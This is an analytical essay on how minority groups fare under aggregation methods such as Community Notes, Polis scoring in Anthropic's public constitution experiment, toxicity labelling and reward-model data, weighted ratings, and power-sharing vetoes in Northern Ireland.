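Defenders of Community Notes can reply that these surveys measure whether people want Syrians to leave, whereas contributors judge whether a note is helpful and pick a reason from a list. Someone who wants every Syrian gone can still see that "send them back" adds no context to a post about school meals. A note that only states an opinion, without a source, should therefore fail however many people share that opinion.

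This is a good reply for bare opinions. It does not apply to platforms that ask participants which proposals they support, where the Turkish figures are close to what the system would receive. For notes, much depends on how easily people can express hostility as a fact with a source.

The Yeniçağ column reports that 223,940 Syrian and Afghan defendants came before Turkish criminal courts in 2025 and that some of them were sentenced. A note with that number and a link to court statistics would look careful, but readers would not learn how many defendants were acquitted or whether Turkish men of the same age appear in court as often. Raters would have to notice these omissions, and people who already associate Syrians with crime have little reason to look for them.

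Even the popular view can be presented as a sourced fact. The same column cites a poll in which 82% of voters wanted Syrians to go home. That figure would be useful context under a minister's claim that Turks are happy to host refugees, but posting it with the same source and wording under a Syrian family's post about their new shop would be a way of telling them to leave.

A note can also cite an outdated source. An older article may correctly describe Syrians receiving health care without paying contributions, but the rules changed in January 2026, so a note that cites it for the current rules would mislead readers.

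Claims about cause are harder to support properly. A note might cite one attack by a Syrian as evidence that refugees have increased terrorism, though a single case cannot establish a trend. Raters who apply the standard strictly would reject the note. But 58% of respondents already believed its conclusion, and people tend to be less demanding about evidence for what they believe.

The sourcing standard should work best against rumours about particular people. After the earthquakes of February 2023, "looting" and "Syrian" became synonymous in parts of Turkish social media, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation. Videos circulated of vigilantes beating people they accused of looting. A note identifying a man in such a video as a Syrian looter would seldom have a reliable source, so raters who follow the instructions would reject it. To counter the rumour,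 they would also need to approve a note saying that nobody had identified him, and do so quickly enough to matter. Notes containing open slurs face a further obstacle on Meta's platforms, because the company does not publish notes that break its content rules, whatever their ratings.

The standard also depends on what sources are available and on what raters understand by "helpful". *WP5.1 Turkey report*, a study of racism on social media, finds that even pro-government outlets make hostility to refugees seem normal, despite official policy, so a hostile note could cite a well-known news organisation. The Oversight Board adds that a "helpful" rating may mean different things in different places, particularly in translation.

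Researchers could test this directly with X's public ratings by pairing Turkish notes about Syrians that have equally good sources, one unflattering and one favourable, and comparing how the same raters treated them. If contributors judge only helpfulness, each camp should rate the two kinds of note about equally. If the unflattering notes do better in both camps, raters are letting their views of Syrians influence what they call helpful, and the formula counts the result as agreement between opponents.

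## Opinion groups in Polis and in public input to AI rules

In Polis, as in the Turkish surveys, participants say whether they agree with a statement. Polis participants also write the statements, and the software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes. Governments including those of Taiwan and Finland have used Polis, and in 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to let members of the public write rules for a language model.

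### How Polis finds groups and scores statements

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software sorts participants into opinion groups. It records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills the gaps with each statement's average vote, and it leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. It divides the map into two, three, four and five clusters and keeps whichever number separates people most clearly.

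A small group forms its own cluster only if it stands out on a map that mostly reflects other people's disagreements. A group of 4% that differs on a few statements seldom stands out, for much the same reason that it doesn't show up in factor models of X's ratings. Even a more widespread second disagreement may not produce a separate group. In a 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan, the map's first direction accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The software reported only two groups, one for Uber and one against.

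Polis usually reports only two opinion groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found that it had done so in 85 of 114 conversations. The number of groups also depends on the order of events, because each update starts from the previous update's groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, mostly increasing.

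To score a statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with it, then multiplies the estimates:

$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \dfrac{\text{agrees}_g + 1}{\text{votes}_g + 2}$

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted and keep a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if all the other groups support it. This is true only if the software has found the small group, and the page adds that the score can vary greatly depending on how the groups are drawn.

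### The score with and without a group for the minority

Suppose 1,000 people take part, 480 in camp A, 480 in camp B and 40 in group C, and everyone votes on everything. Everyone outside C agrees with a statement that harms C, and everyone in C disagrees. If the software finds two groups and 20 members of C land in each, the score is

$\left(\dfrac{481}{502}\right)^2 \approx 0.918$

If C has a group of its own, the score is

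$\left(\dfrac{481}{482}\right)^2 \times \dfrac{1}{42} \approx 0.024$

A second statement would help C. Everyone in C agrees with it, and so do 80% of A and 80% of B.

| Statement | C spread over two groups | C in its own group |
|---|---|---|
| Harms C | 0.918 | 0.024 |
| Helps C | 0.651 | 0.623 |

Having its own group lets C block the harmful statement but slightly lowers the helpful statement's score. The score falls because the helpful statement's supporters in C no longer raise the averages of the other two groups, and because the software multiplies by one more number below 1.

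A helpful statement may also reach too few people. Polis shows participants one statement at a time and favours those that others have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposes, if the two separate the groups equally well. Passes lower the weight too, and people may well pass on a statement about a group they know nothing about. Gelauff points out that a few early passes can keep a statement out of sight for a long time. (A bug switched this ordering off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

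### Anthropic's experiment in 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges which of two responses fits a principle better. The developers then use those judgments in training. Anthropic's staff wrote the original constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked Americans to write another.

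*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, the organisers received more nonsense and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have neither read about it nor discussed it, and the screening would have excluded a larger share of any minority with less exposure to AI.

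Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups. They had 708 and 386 members in the raw data, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the project.

The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's group score and took the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723. They then merged similar statements into 75 principles and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

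A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% approval in each to pass. A minority spread evenly across the two groups would therefore have had to make up about 15% of participants to block a statement that everyone else supported.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is right about minorities that Polis did not detect, but the smaller opinion group did have protection. If all 708 members of the larger group and half of the smaller one had approved a statement, it would have had 82% support overall but a score of only about 0.50.

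The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. They tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability and physical appearance, and the two models did about equally well on knowledge and mathematics. Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small.

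Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability, but they had no direct test of whether a model follows its principles. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake. A principle about disability can't have much effect if it applies to few of the prompts.

### What three minorities got into the rules

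Disabled people benefited when the researchers merged three statements from participants into a principle favouring responses that are accessible to, and understanding of, people with disabilities. Anthropic's own list had no specific focus on accessibility. Disabled people and their relatives probably belonged to both opinion groups, and few people object to accessibility in general terms. A minority can get a rule passed without having its own opinion group if both groups sympathise with it.

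The public's principles gave religious minorities less protection than Anthropic's list, which explicitly protects freedom of religion. One of the public's principles is to accept different types of people, and it mentions religion alongside race, age, sexual orientation and economic background. Another, which favours the response that least promotes "extreme beliefs", could even count against a small religion if most people find its teachings strange.

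None of the 75 principles mentions language. In its own list, Anthropic opposes discrimination based on language and includes four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The organisers included "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" in the 21 statements that started the conversation, but it isn't among the final principles. The instructions were in English, so people who read little English could hardly have proposed or supported a rule about language.

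The final list also leaves out an opening statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, though it includes principles about equal treatment and against racism. Participants in both groups evidently agreed that the AI should treat everyone alike, but probably disagreed about giving anyone priority. That is a problem for minorities whose needs differ from other people's, since they may need rules of their own.

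The published analysis does not show how members of these minorities voted. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group because of the privacy risks and because they did not want to claim that participants spoke for particular groups. They acknowledge that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented. However, it would have been imprecise, because the 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, and a group making up 4% of participants would have cast five or six of the votes on a typical statement.

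### What has happened since

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Anthropic says the document is even more central to training than its earlier constitutions were. *Claude's Constitution* credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen outside names, two of them Catholic clergy.

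An outside reviewer, like a member of a citizens' assembly, can explain a harm to the people writing the rules, but members of a religion with no reviewer depend on someone else to raise their concerns. Lawfare, a website about law and security, treats it as an open question who outside the company may shape the constitution.

Meta has collected public preferences on a much larger scale, though not to write a constitution. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in local languages. People chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected three of the four to express different values. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. The models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression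 and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Minority preferences can be missed before anyone combines votes. Developers usually ask people to choose among responses that models have written. If a religious user would like an answer that refers to faith and none of the options does, her choice can't reveal that preference. The researchers found that a set of four ordinary responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. They used the second method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The dataset should help religious people who prefer traditional answers, but if members of a small religion want something else, they could still find no suitable option.

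### Three named groups in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues

Anthropic let Polis find the groups. In the dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held between April and July 2024, the organisers named the groups in advance (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*).

The organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They decided that the obvious division into two sides would risk marginalising these citizens, who may not fully identify with either. With a separate group for them, a statement that only they rejected would score zero under the minimum rule, as with group C in the 100-rater example.

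Each group first held a dialogue of its own, to build trust. About 120 people then took part in a joint one, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They wrote statements on Remesh and voted on some of each other's, and the software predicted the missing votes. The researchers picked out promising statements in two ways:

- They took each statement's lowest approval rate in any named demographic group and kept those above a threshold.
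- They fitted the Community Notes model and kept statements with a high intercept and a factor near zero.

A statement could qualify by either method. The researchers added the second because the first could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict. With many groups defined by age, gender, religiosity and other traits, this would happen if the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup disliked the statement. A language model then condensed the selected statements, and people from all sides reviewed the wording. Participants voted on every condensed statement, so this step needed no predictions, and the researchers again reported the lowest approval among the three groups. A statement that one group disliked could therefore be selected, but the final vote would show that group's low approval.

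At least 90% of every group approved the five demands to world leaders, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first among them. The project also published five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84% approval. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest approval, at 84%. The participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the figures are weak evidence about the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

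### Whether to name the groups

Naming Palestinian citizens of Israel as a group gave them a full say in the score, however few of them took part, but did not ensure that any of the results would be about them. None of the ten statements concerns their position within Israel, and two refer to "both" sides or peoples. In their own dialogue, they had expressed hopes for a safe and equal society and better job opportunities. The choice of topics may explain the omission, and the researchers published only some of the results. Still, the score gave the group the power to block a statement, but not the guarantee of getting one approved that justified representation offers.

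Someone also has to choose the groups. In the dialogues, Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the important decisions together. A government running a consultation on its own might leave out a minority it finds inconvenient, or one it has never thought about. Polis needs no official list of groups, nobody has to disclose a religion or disability, and the software can find a division the organisers did not expect.

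People also belong to more than one group. A deaf Muslim woman may have needs that neither deaf people nor Muslims in general share. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of people in Anthropic's experiment.

With Polis's score and the cut-off from 2023, a statement needs higher approval as the number of groups grows. If it is equally popular in every group, it needs 85% approval with two groups, 90% with three and 97% with ten. Using the lowest group's approval rate as the score avoids this, but that rate is sensitive to chance when groups are small. Suppose there are 20 separate groups of ten people, each person has a 90% chance of approving a statement, and the organisers require 80% approval in every group. The statement would fail about three times in four, even though every group was equally likely to approve it.

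Polis allows a compromise. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that people can define groups by the answers to hand-picked statements. Organisers can already include statements about the participants, such as "I have a disability", and could score everyone who agrees as an extra group. Participants could remain anonymous, but then nobody could check who belongs. In the example with 1,000 people, if 40 outsiders claimed to be members of C and approved the harmful statement, its score would rise from 0.024 to about 0.5. Getting the statement past the cut-off that Anthropic used would take about 108 such outsiders.

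## Toxicity labels when the raters are not the people targeted

Companies that want to filter hateful text pay people to label examples, then train a model to reproduce the labels. These raters mostly judge posts about other people, unlike participants in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, who voted on statements about their own future. A rater who has never met a Muslim may decide whether a post about Muslims counts as hateful.

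A bridging formula uses information about which raters usually disagree, but none about whom an item harms. In the 100-rater example, the four people the note maligns therefore have the same say as any other four. Researchers who study labelling can often distinguish the people who judged a text from the people it harms, because they know both the raters' identities and the group each text targets.

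### What a model learns from averaged labels

Most projects collect three to five labels per text and treat the majority or average label as the truth. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained on these combined labels learns the view of the largest group of raters. Training on the individual labels instead does not change this if the model still makes one prediction per text, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label.

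Suppose that raters score toxicity from 0 to 4, where 1 means "slightly toxic". If the four members of C give a post a 4 and everyone else gives it a 0, the model learns to predict

$\dfrac{96 \times 0 + 4 \times 4}{100} = 0.16$

and the filter lets the post through. In practice, C's opinion would seldom reach the data at all. If five people drawn at random from a large population with the same proportions rate each post, there is an 18% chance that any of them belongs to C, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance that most of them do.

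Balancing the raters by party does not help. Camps A and B already supply 48 raters each, and replacing raters from one camp with raters from the other would leave the average at 0.16.

### Experiments up to 2023

In the first of two experiments in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their own beliefs. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, found the hostile posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but not significantly more racist.

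The political split partly favours bridging, because liberals would often withhold approval from an anti-Black post even if no Black person rated it.

In the second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post had two white conservative, two white liberal and two Black raters. This design shows the limits of party balance, because the four white raters were already balanced and the researchers still had to reserve places for Black raters. They also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

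Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, lets a designer choose whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The designer sets the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The program draws 100 juries of matching raters, averages the predicted scores within each, and takes the median of those averages. The researchers trained the model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for white raters. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.60.

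The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. In the juries chosen by the 16 moderators whose answers could be analysed, the share of non-white people was 2.9 times that in the original pool, which was 74% white, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. The shares of liberals and conservatives stayed roughly the same. These juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary model's on 13.6% of comments. Jury learning also predicted ratings more accurately when the mix of raters stayed the same, so some of those differences may be due to the better model rather than the new members.

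A designer can also reserve jury seats based on a comment's subject, for instance six for women whenever the comment contains "#metoo". In the example above, a jury proportional to the pool would give C half a seat. Reserving three seats for C would raise the jury's average to 1, enough for the comment to count as toxic.

Someone still has to notice that a post is about C. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates this step. One model identifies the group a text targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. On the same comments that Gordon and colleagues used, this reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59. In a check of 100 posts, the first model identified exactly the right groups in 58% of cases and at least partly the right ones in 81%. The second model was least accurate for a few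 groups, including transgender raters, with errors above 1.24, so it may fail some of the people it is most meant to help. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings, not as a substitute for ratings.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a large and varied pool of raters. All 104 American raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The pool included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 13 multiracial and 25 white raters. That is far more balanced than the usual pool, but a majority vote would still overrule any one of these groups that disagreed with the rest. If only the Black raters found an answer unsafe, they would have 22% of the vote.

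The crowd was also more lenient than the company's safety experts. On 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd's majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened on 4%. Neither verdict shows how the people harmed would judge the conversations. The dataset records raters' race, gender and age but not their religion or disabilities, so nobody can use it to find out what Muslim raters thought of an answer about Islam.

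### Targeted raters in newer experiments

Research since 2025 supports including the people targeted, but it also gives reasons to doubt that belonging to a group makes someone a better judge. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these disagreements, outsiders saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Ignoring the people targeted can therefore lead a filter to remove too much as well as too little.

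The team then trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested how well it reproduced the judgments of targeted people.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members only | 75.2% |

The test had 669 posts, so the gap between the last two rows is about two posts. Giving targeted people half of the ratings brought nearly all of the benefit, but that is far more than 4%. The test also uses members' judgments as the correct answers, so it can't show that those judgments are better.

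*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares raters' labels with the emotions that the writers of posts said they were expressing. Belonging to the writer's group seems to help a little, since raters from that group detected a median of 60% of these emotions, against 56% for outsiders, and were no more likely to report emotions that the writer had not.

In an experiment reported in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. These raters found the posts more relevant to their own lives but did not rate them as more harmful. A short conversation beforehand, in which a chatbot asked raters about their experiences, raised harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5 and lowered agreement among raters. The study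 used only 30 posts, all chosen to be hard to judge, so it may have missed a modest effect of relevant experience.

Identity is also a weak predictor of how an individual will rate a text. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. Munir and colleagues report that Orlikowski and colleagues found a rater's own earlier judgments to predict new ones far better than demographics do. But in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues note that the effects of identity seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, which is the relevant case here.

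### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models also collect ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many of these ratings come from a very small pool of people, some of them the developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Switching to another reward model may not change which groups' opinions are best reflected in the scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with the opinions of various social groups and finds that the order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, is much the same across models.

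Raters can differ more by race than by politics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Black participants rated answers as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, while conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did. A panel with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals but few Black members would miss the larger gap.

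One remedy is to train on the preferences of a representative panel, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does. Like a citizens' assembly, such a panel corrects for a biased sample, but a small group still gets few seats. Few developers could assemble one from existing data, because public preference datasets rarely record who the raters are.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adjusts the weight of minority preferences and damps those that are extreme within the minority. The damping is meant to keep prejudice out of the model, but it could also mute an objection that only part of the minority shares. According to the paper, national averages can hide minorities within a country.

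Preference data have another problem that better sampling can't fix. A toxicity dataset can record which group a post targets, but an answer about school meals or house prices has no obvious target and may harm someone who is neither the user nor a rater.

### Counting affected people's ratings for more

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for deferring to the group that a text targets. The group's members are most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) develops the first reason into a general proposal to weight people's say by how much they have at stake, so that a large group with little to lose can't automatically override a small one that bears the consequences.

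Let $y_r$ be 1 if rater $r$ approves an item and 0 if not. Raters in the targeted group have a weight $w_r = w$, and everyone else has a weight of 1. The weighted approval is

$S = \dfrac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$

For the harmful note that the 96 approve and C rejects, this gives $96/(96+4w)$. In the Community Notes model, the weight would multiply each squared error. Under the assumptions of the 100-rater example, the note's intercept would then be about 0.5 minus C's share of the total weight.

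| Weight on each member of C | C's share of the total weight | Harmful note: approval | Harmful note: intercept | Correction that only C supports: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96% | 0.46 | 4% |
| 3 | 11% | 89% | 0.39 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 0.33 | 17% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |

Giving C's four members a weight of 3 keeps the harmful note below the 0.40 intercept that Birdwatch required in 2022, and a weight of 5 keeps it below the older 84% threshold. The correction would need a weight of 126 to reach 84% and 216 to reach an intercept of 0.40. A weight of 216 would let those four members publish nearly anything about themselves. Because the thresholds for publication are high, a modest weight can easily stop a note but can almost never get one published.

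Toxicity labels are less lopsided, because the average only has to reach 1 on a scale that runs to 4. In the earlier example, a weight of 8 for C would be enough to get the post labelled toxic.

Large weights also make the result depend on very few people. A standard measure of this divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the number of equally weighted raters that would be as informative, which is 88 when $w$ is 3 and 15 when $w$ is 24.

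Any such rule needs to define which harms count. A true note may embarrass a minister, but giving him extra weight for that would defeat the purpose. A platform could restrict the extra weight to groups that discrimination law protects, and apply it only to the question of whether an item demeans them. C's members are well placed to judge whether a word is an insult, but they have no special knowledge of whether a crime statistic is correct, and they have an interest in the answer.

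### Disagreement within the group

Members of a group often disagree about what harms them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQ+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. Agreement within the three groups was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random answers. Only 21 people completed the task, and reclaimed slurs are an unusually hard case. But *ModelCitizens*, which Chance also worked on, had recommended members' ratings as the gold standard, and her team now concludes that membership alone can't provide one.

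This is a strong objection to letting one member speak for the whole group, or to treating the group's average as its opinion. It is a weaker objection to a weight, which applies to each person separately. With a weight of 5, the harmful note would fail if three of C's four members rejected it (intercept 0.37) but pass if two did (0.41). If members are divided, the weight largely cancels out.

It also matters why affected people should count for more. If it is because they are better judges, the results of Munir and colleagues are a problem, and a developer should test that claim before relying on it. Disagreement among affected people matters much less if they should count for more because they are the ones harmed. People who live beside a planned motorway, for example, should still be heard even when they disagree with each other about it.

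### Disclosure and false claims

A platform can't weight members of C without knowing who they are. Fleisig and colleagues found that three questions, about race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, predicted ratings as well as a full set of demographic questions. Asking fewer questions is less intrusive, but race is still sensitive information, and predicting someone's ratings doesn't establish that they belong to the group. Detailed answers can also identify people. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than nine in ten distinct sets of answers came from only one rater each. They add that members of a group facing serious persecution in their country may not be safe identifying themselves at all.

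Software can group raters who tend to agree without needing to know their identity. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this predicts labels better than a majority vote does. But groups learned from behaviour are likely to miss a minority of 4%, as they do in Polis. It may be more promising for a community organisation to recruit the raters and keep their names, so that the platform sees only the ratings. Chance and colleagues recruited raters through such organisations, including Black in AI and Queer in AI, but collected the personal details themselves.

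Extra weight also gives outsiders a reason to pose as members. Suppose all 100 raters would approve a note that helps C if they rated honestly, but some of those outside C want to block it. Under the 84% rule without weights, 17 of them would have to reject it. If they falsely claim to belong to C, five rejections are enough to block it when the weight is 5, and two are enough when the weight is 24.

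Even honest raters can give conflicting answers about their experience. Munir and colleagues used a recruitment filter to find 12 people without direct experience of belonging to a religious minority, but five of them later said they had direct personal experience of the topic. Both answers were probably honest, since the second question was broader.

A community organisation could vouch for its members, which would make impostors rarer but give the organisation power over who counts as a member. A platform could instead ignore ratings from people whose past ratings differ from those of other members. That would catch careless impostors but also exclude members who sincerely disagree with the rest of their group.

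### Work for the people harmed, and people who cannot rate

Under the proposal, the targets of abuse would have to read more of it. Several people in the study by Munir and colleagues disclosed experiences of discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status, and the researchers say that anyone who uses their method at scale should treat this emotional labour as a burden on the workers. Of the 54 people who signed up for the study by Chance and colleagues, 61% did not finish. Those who did received a $45 gift card, while contributors to Community Notes are unpaid.

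Paying raters is part of the answer. A developer can also ask for fewer ratings by using predictions like those of Fleisig and colleagues to find the posts on which a targeted group probably disagrees with everyone else. The weight helps a little, because each rating from a member counts for more. But if C has only four members in the pool, the same four people will see every post about C, however well the developer chooses.

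Giving a group's ratings more weight does not help members who do not rate. Some are missing because participation is low, as on Community Notes, and others because they are excluded before anyone is invited. *ModelCitizens* started from posts about 13 vulnerable groups and kept eight, partly because those eight were well represented on Prolific, the website where the team hired raters. Raters also had to live in the United States and speak fluent English. A Syrian in Turkey or a child could not have taken part, even if the posts were about them.

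Someone else can rate on behalf of the people targeted. A refugee organisation may know a good deal about what its clients find threatening, and a model trained on the judgments of Syrians elsewhere might predict some of what Syrians in Turkey would say. Both are guesses about people nobody has asked, and giving those guesses a high weight would magnify any mistakes. *The Axiom of Consent* recognises a similar limit to its own proposal. It says that a right not open to trade-offs should be protected by limiting which options are permitted, before anyone's say is weighted. Such a rule could protect people whether or not they ever rate anything.

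## Power-sharing and minority vetoes in Northern Ireland and Bosnia

A constitution can let a group veto a decision instead of giving its votes extra weight. Minority vetoes are one of four parts of consociational democracy, a form of power-sharing for deeply divided societies. The other three are a government that includes all the main groups, proportional shares of seats and public jobs, and self-rule for each group in its own affairs. The reasoning, as Drake and McCulloch explain it, is that simple majority rule can permanently shut the smaller group out of power in a society split along ethnic or religious lines.

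Northern Ireland and Bosnia adopted minority vetoes in the agreements that ended their conflicts. Each agreement names the groups that hold a veto and leaves some people outside those groups.

### Counting votes in the Northern Ireland Assembly

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 largely ended a thirty-year conflict over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, as unionists want, or join the Republic of Ireland, as nationalists want. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly each register as unionist, nationalist or other. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a few, such as approving the budget, need cross-community support. CAJ (2018), a human rights organisation in Belfast, sets out the Agreement's rules. A proposal has cross-community support if it passes either of two tests:

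- **Parallel consent:** more than half of all members voting, more than half of the unionists voting and more than half of the nationalists voting.
- **Weighted majority:** at least 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

Members who register as "other" have no threshold of their own, so their votes count only toward the total, whereas a unionist's vote also counts toward the unionist share. The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. The table shows how many members of each group would have to oppose a proposal to defeat it if everyone else voted for it.

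| Registration | Members | Votes needed to defeat a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 37 | 23 |
| Nationalist | 35 | 22 |
| Other | 18 | 45 |

So 23 unionists can defeat a proposal that the remaining 67 members, 74% of the chamber, support. All 18 others together can't stop one that both camps want, and would need half the seats in the Assembly to do so. (Their votes do matter when the camps are divided. If 20 unionists and 20 nationalists support a proposal, it needs six others to reach a majority.)

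Whether members were registered as "unionist" or "other" once decided who led Northern Ireland's government. In November 2001 more than 70% of members voted for David Trimble as First Minister, but he lost because unionists voted 30 to 29 against him. Days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which seeks support from both communities, changed their registration from "other" to "unionist", and he won. Members can now change their registration only if they change party.

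The label "Other" applies to politicians and doesn't cover everyone whose interests fall outside the main divide. Gay people, migrants and disabled people may vote for unionist or nationalist parties, whose members then decide how much weight to give those voters' interests.

### The petition of concern and the vote on same-sex marriage

Thirty members can demand cross-community support on other votes by signing a petition of concern. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* covers the 2011–2016 Assembly, in which only the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough members to bring a petition alone. Professor Tonge told MPs that the petition "clearly was used as a veto" in those years, often by the DUP on its own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021).

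With 38 seats, the DUP could also defeat a proposal on its own in the vote that followed. The 2011 election had returned 56 unionists to an Assembly of 108. If all 38 DUP members opposed a proposal, at most 18 of the 56 unionists, or 32%, could support it. The proposal would then fail both tests, however the other 70 members voted.

On 2 November 2015, after rejecting the idea four times, the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for a motion calling for same-sex marriage. The DUP had lodged a petition of concern, so the motion needed cross-community support and failed. It would have failed even without the unionist threshold, because 53 of 105 votes is well short of the required 60%. The motion only asked the government to bring in a bill, so passing it would not have changed the law, but the DUP could have blocked a bill in the same way.

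Gay couples come from both communities. Same-sex marriage won a simple majority but failed under a rule that required both communities to agree, which harmed these couples by omission. Members of the DUP were entitled to oppose same-sex marriage, and the rules allowed petitions on any subject. But the petition exists to stop one community from dominating the other, and it is hard to see how same-sex marriage would harm unionists as a community.

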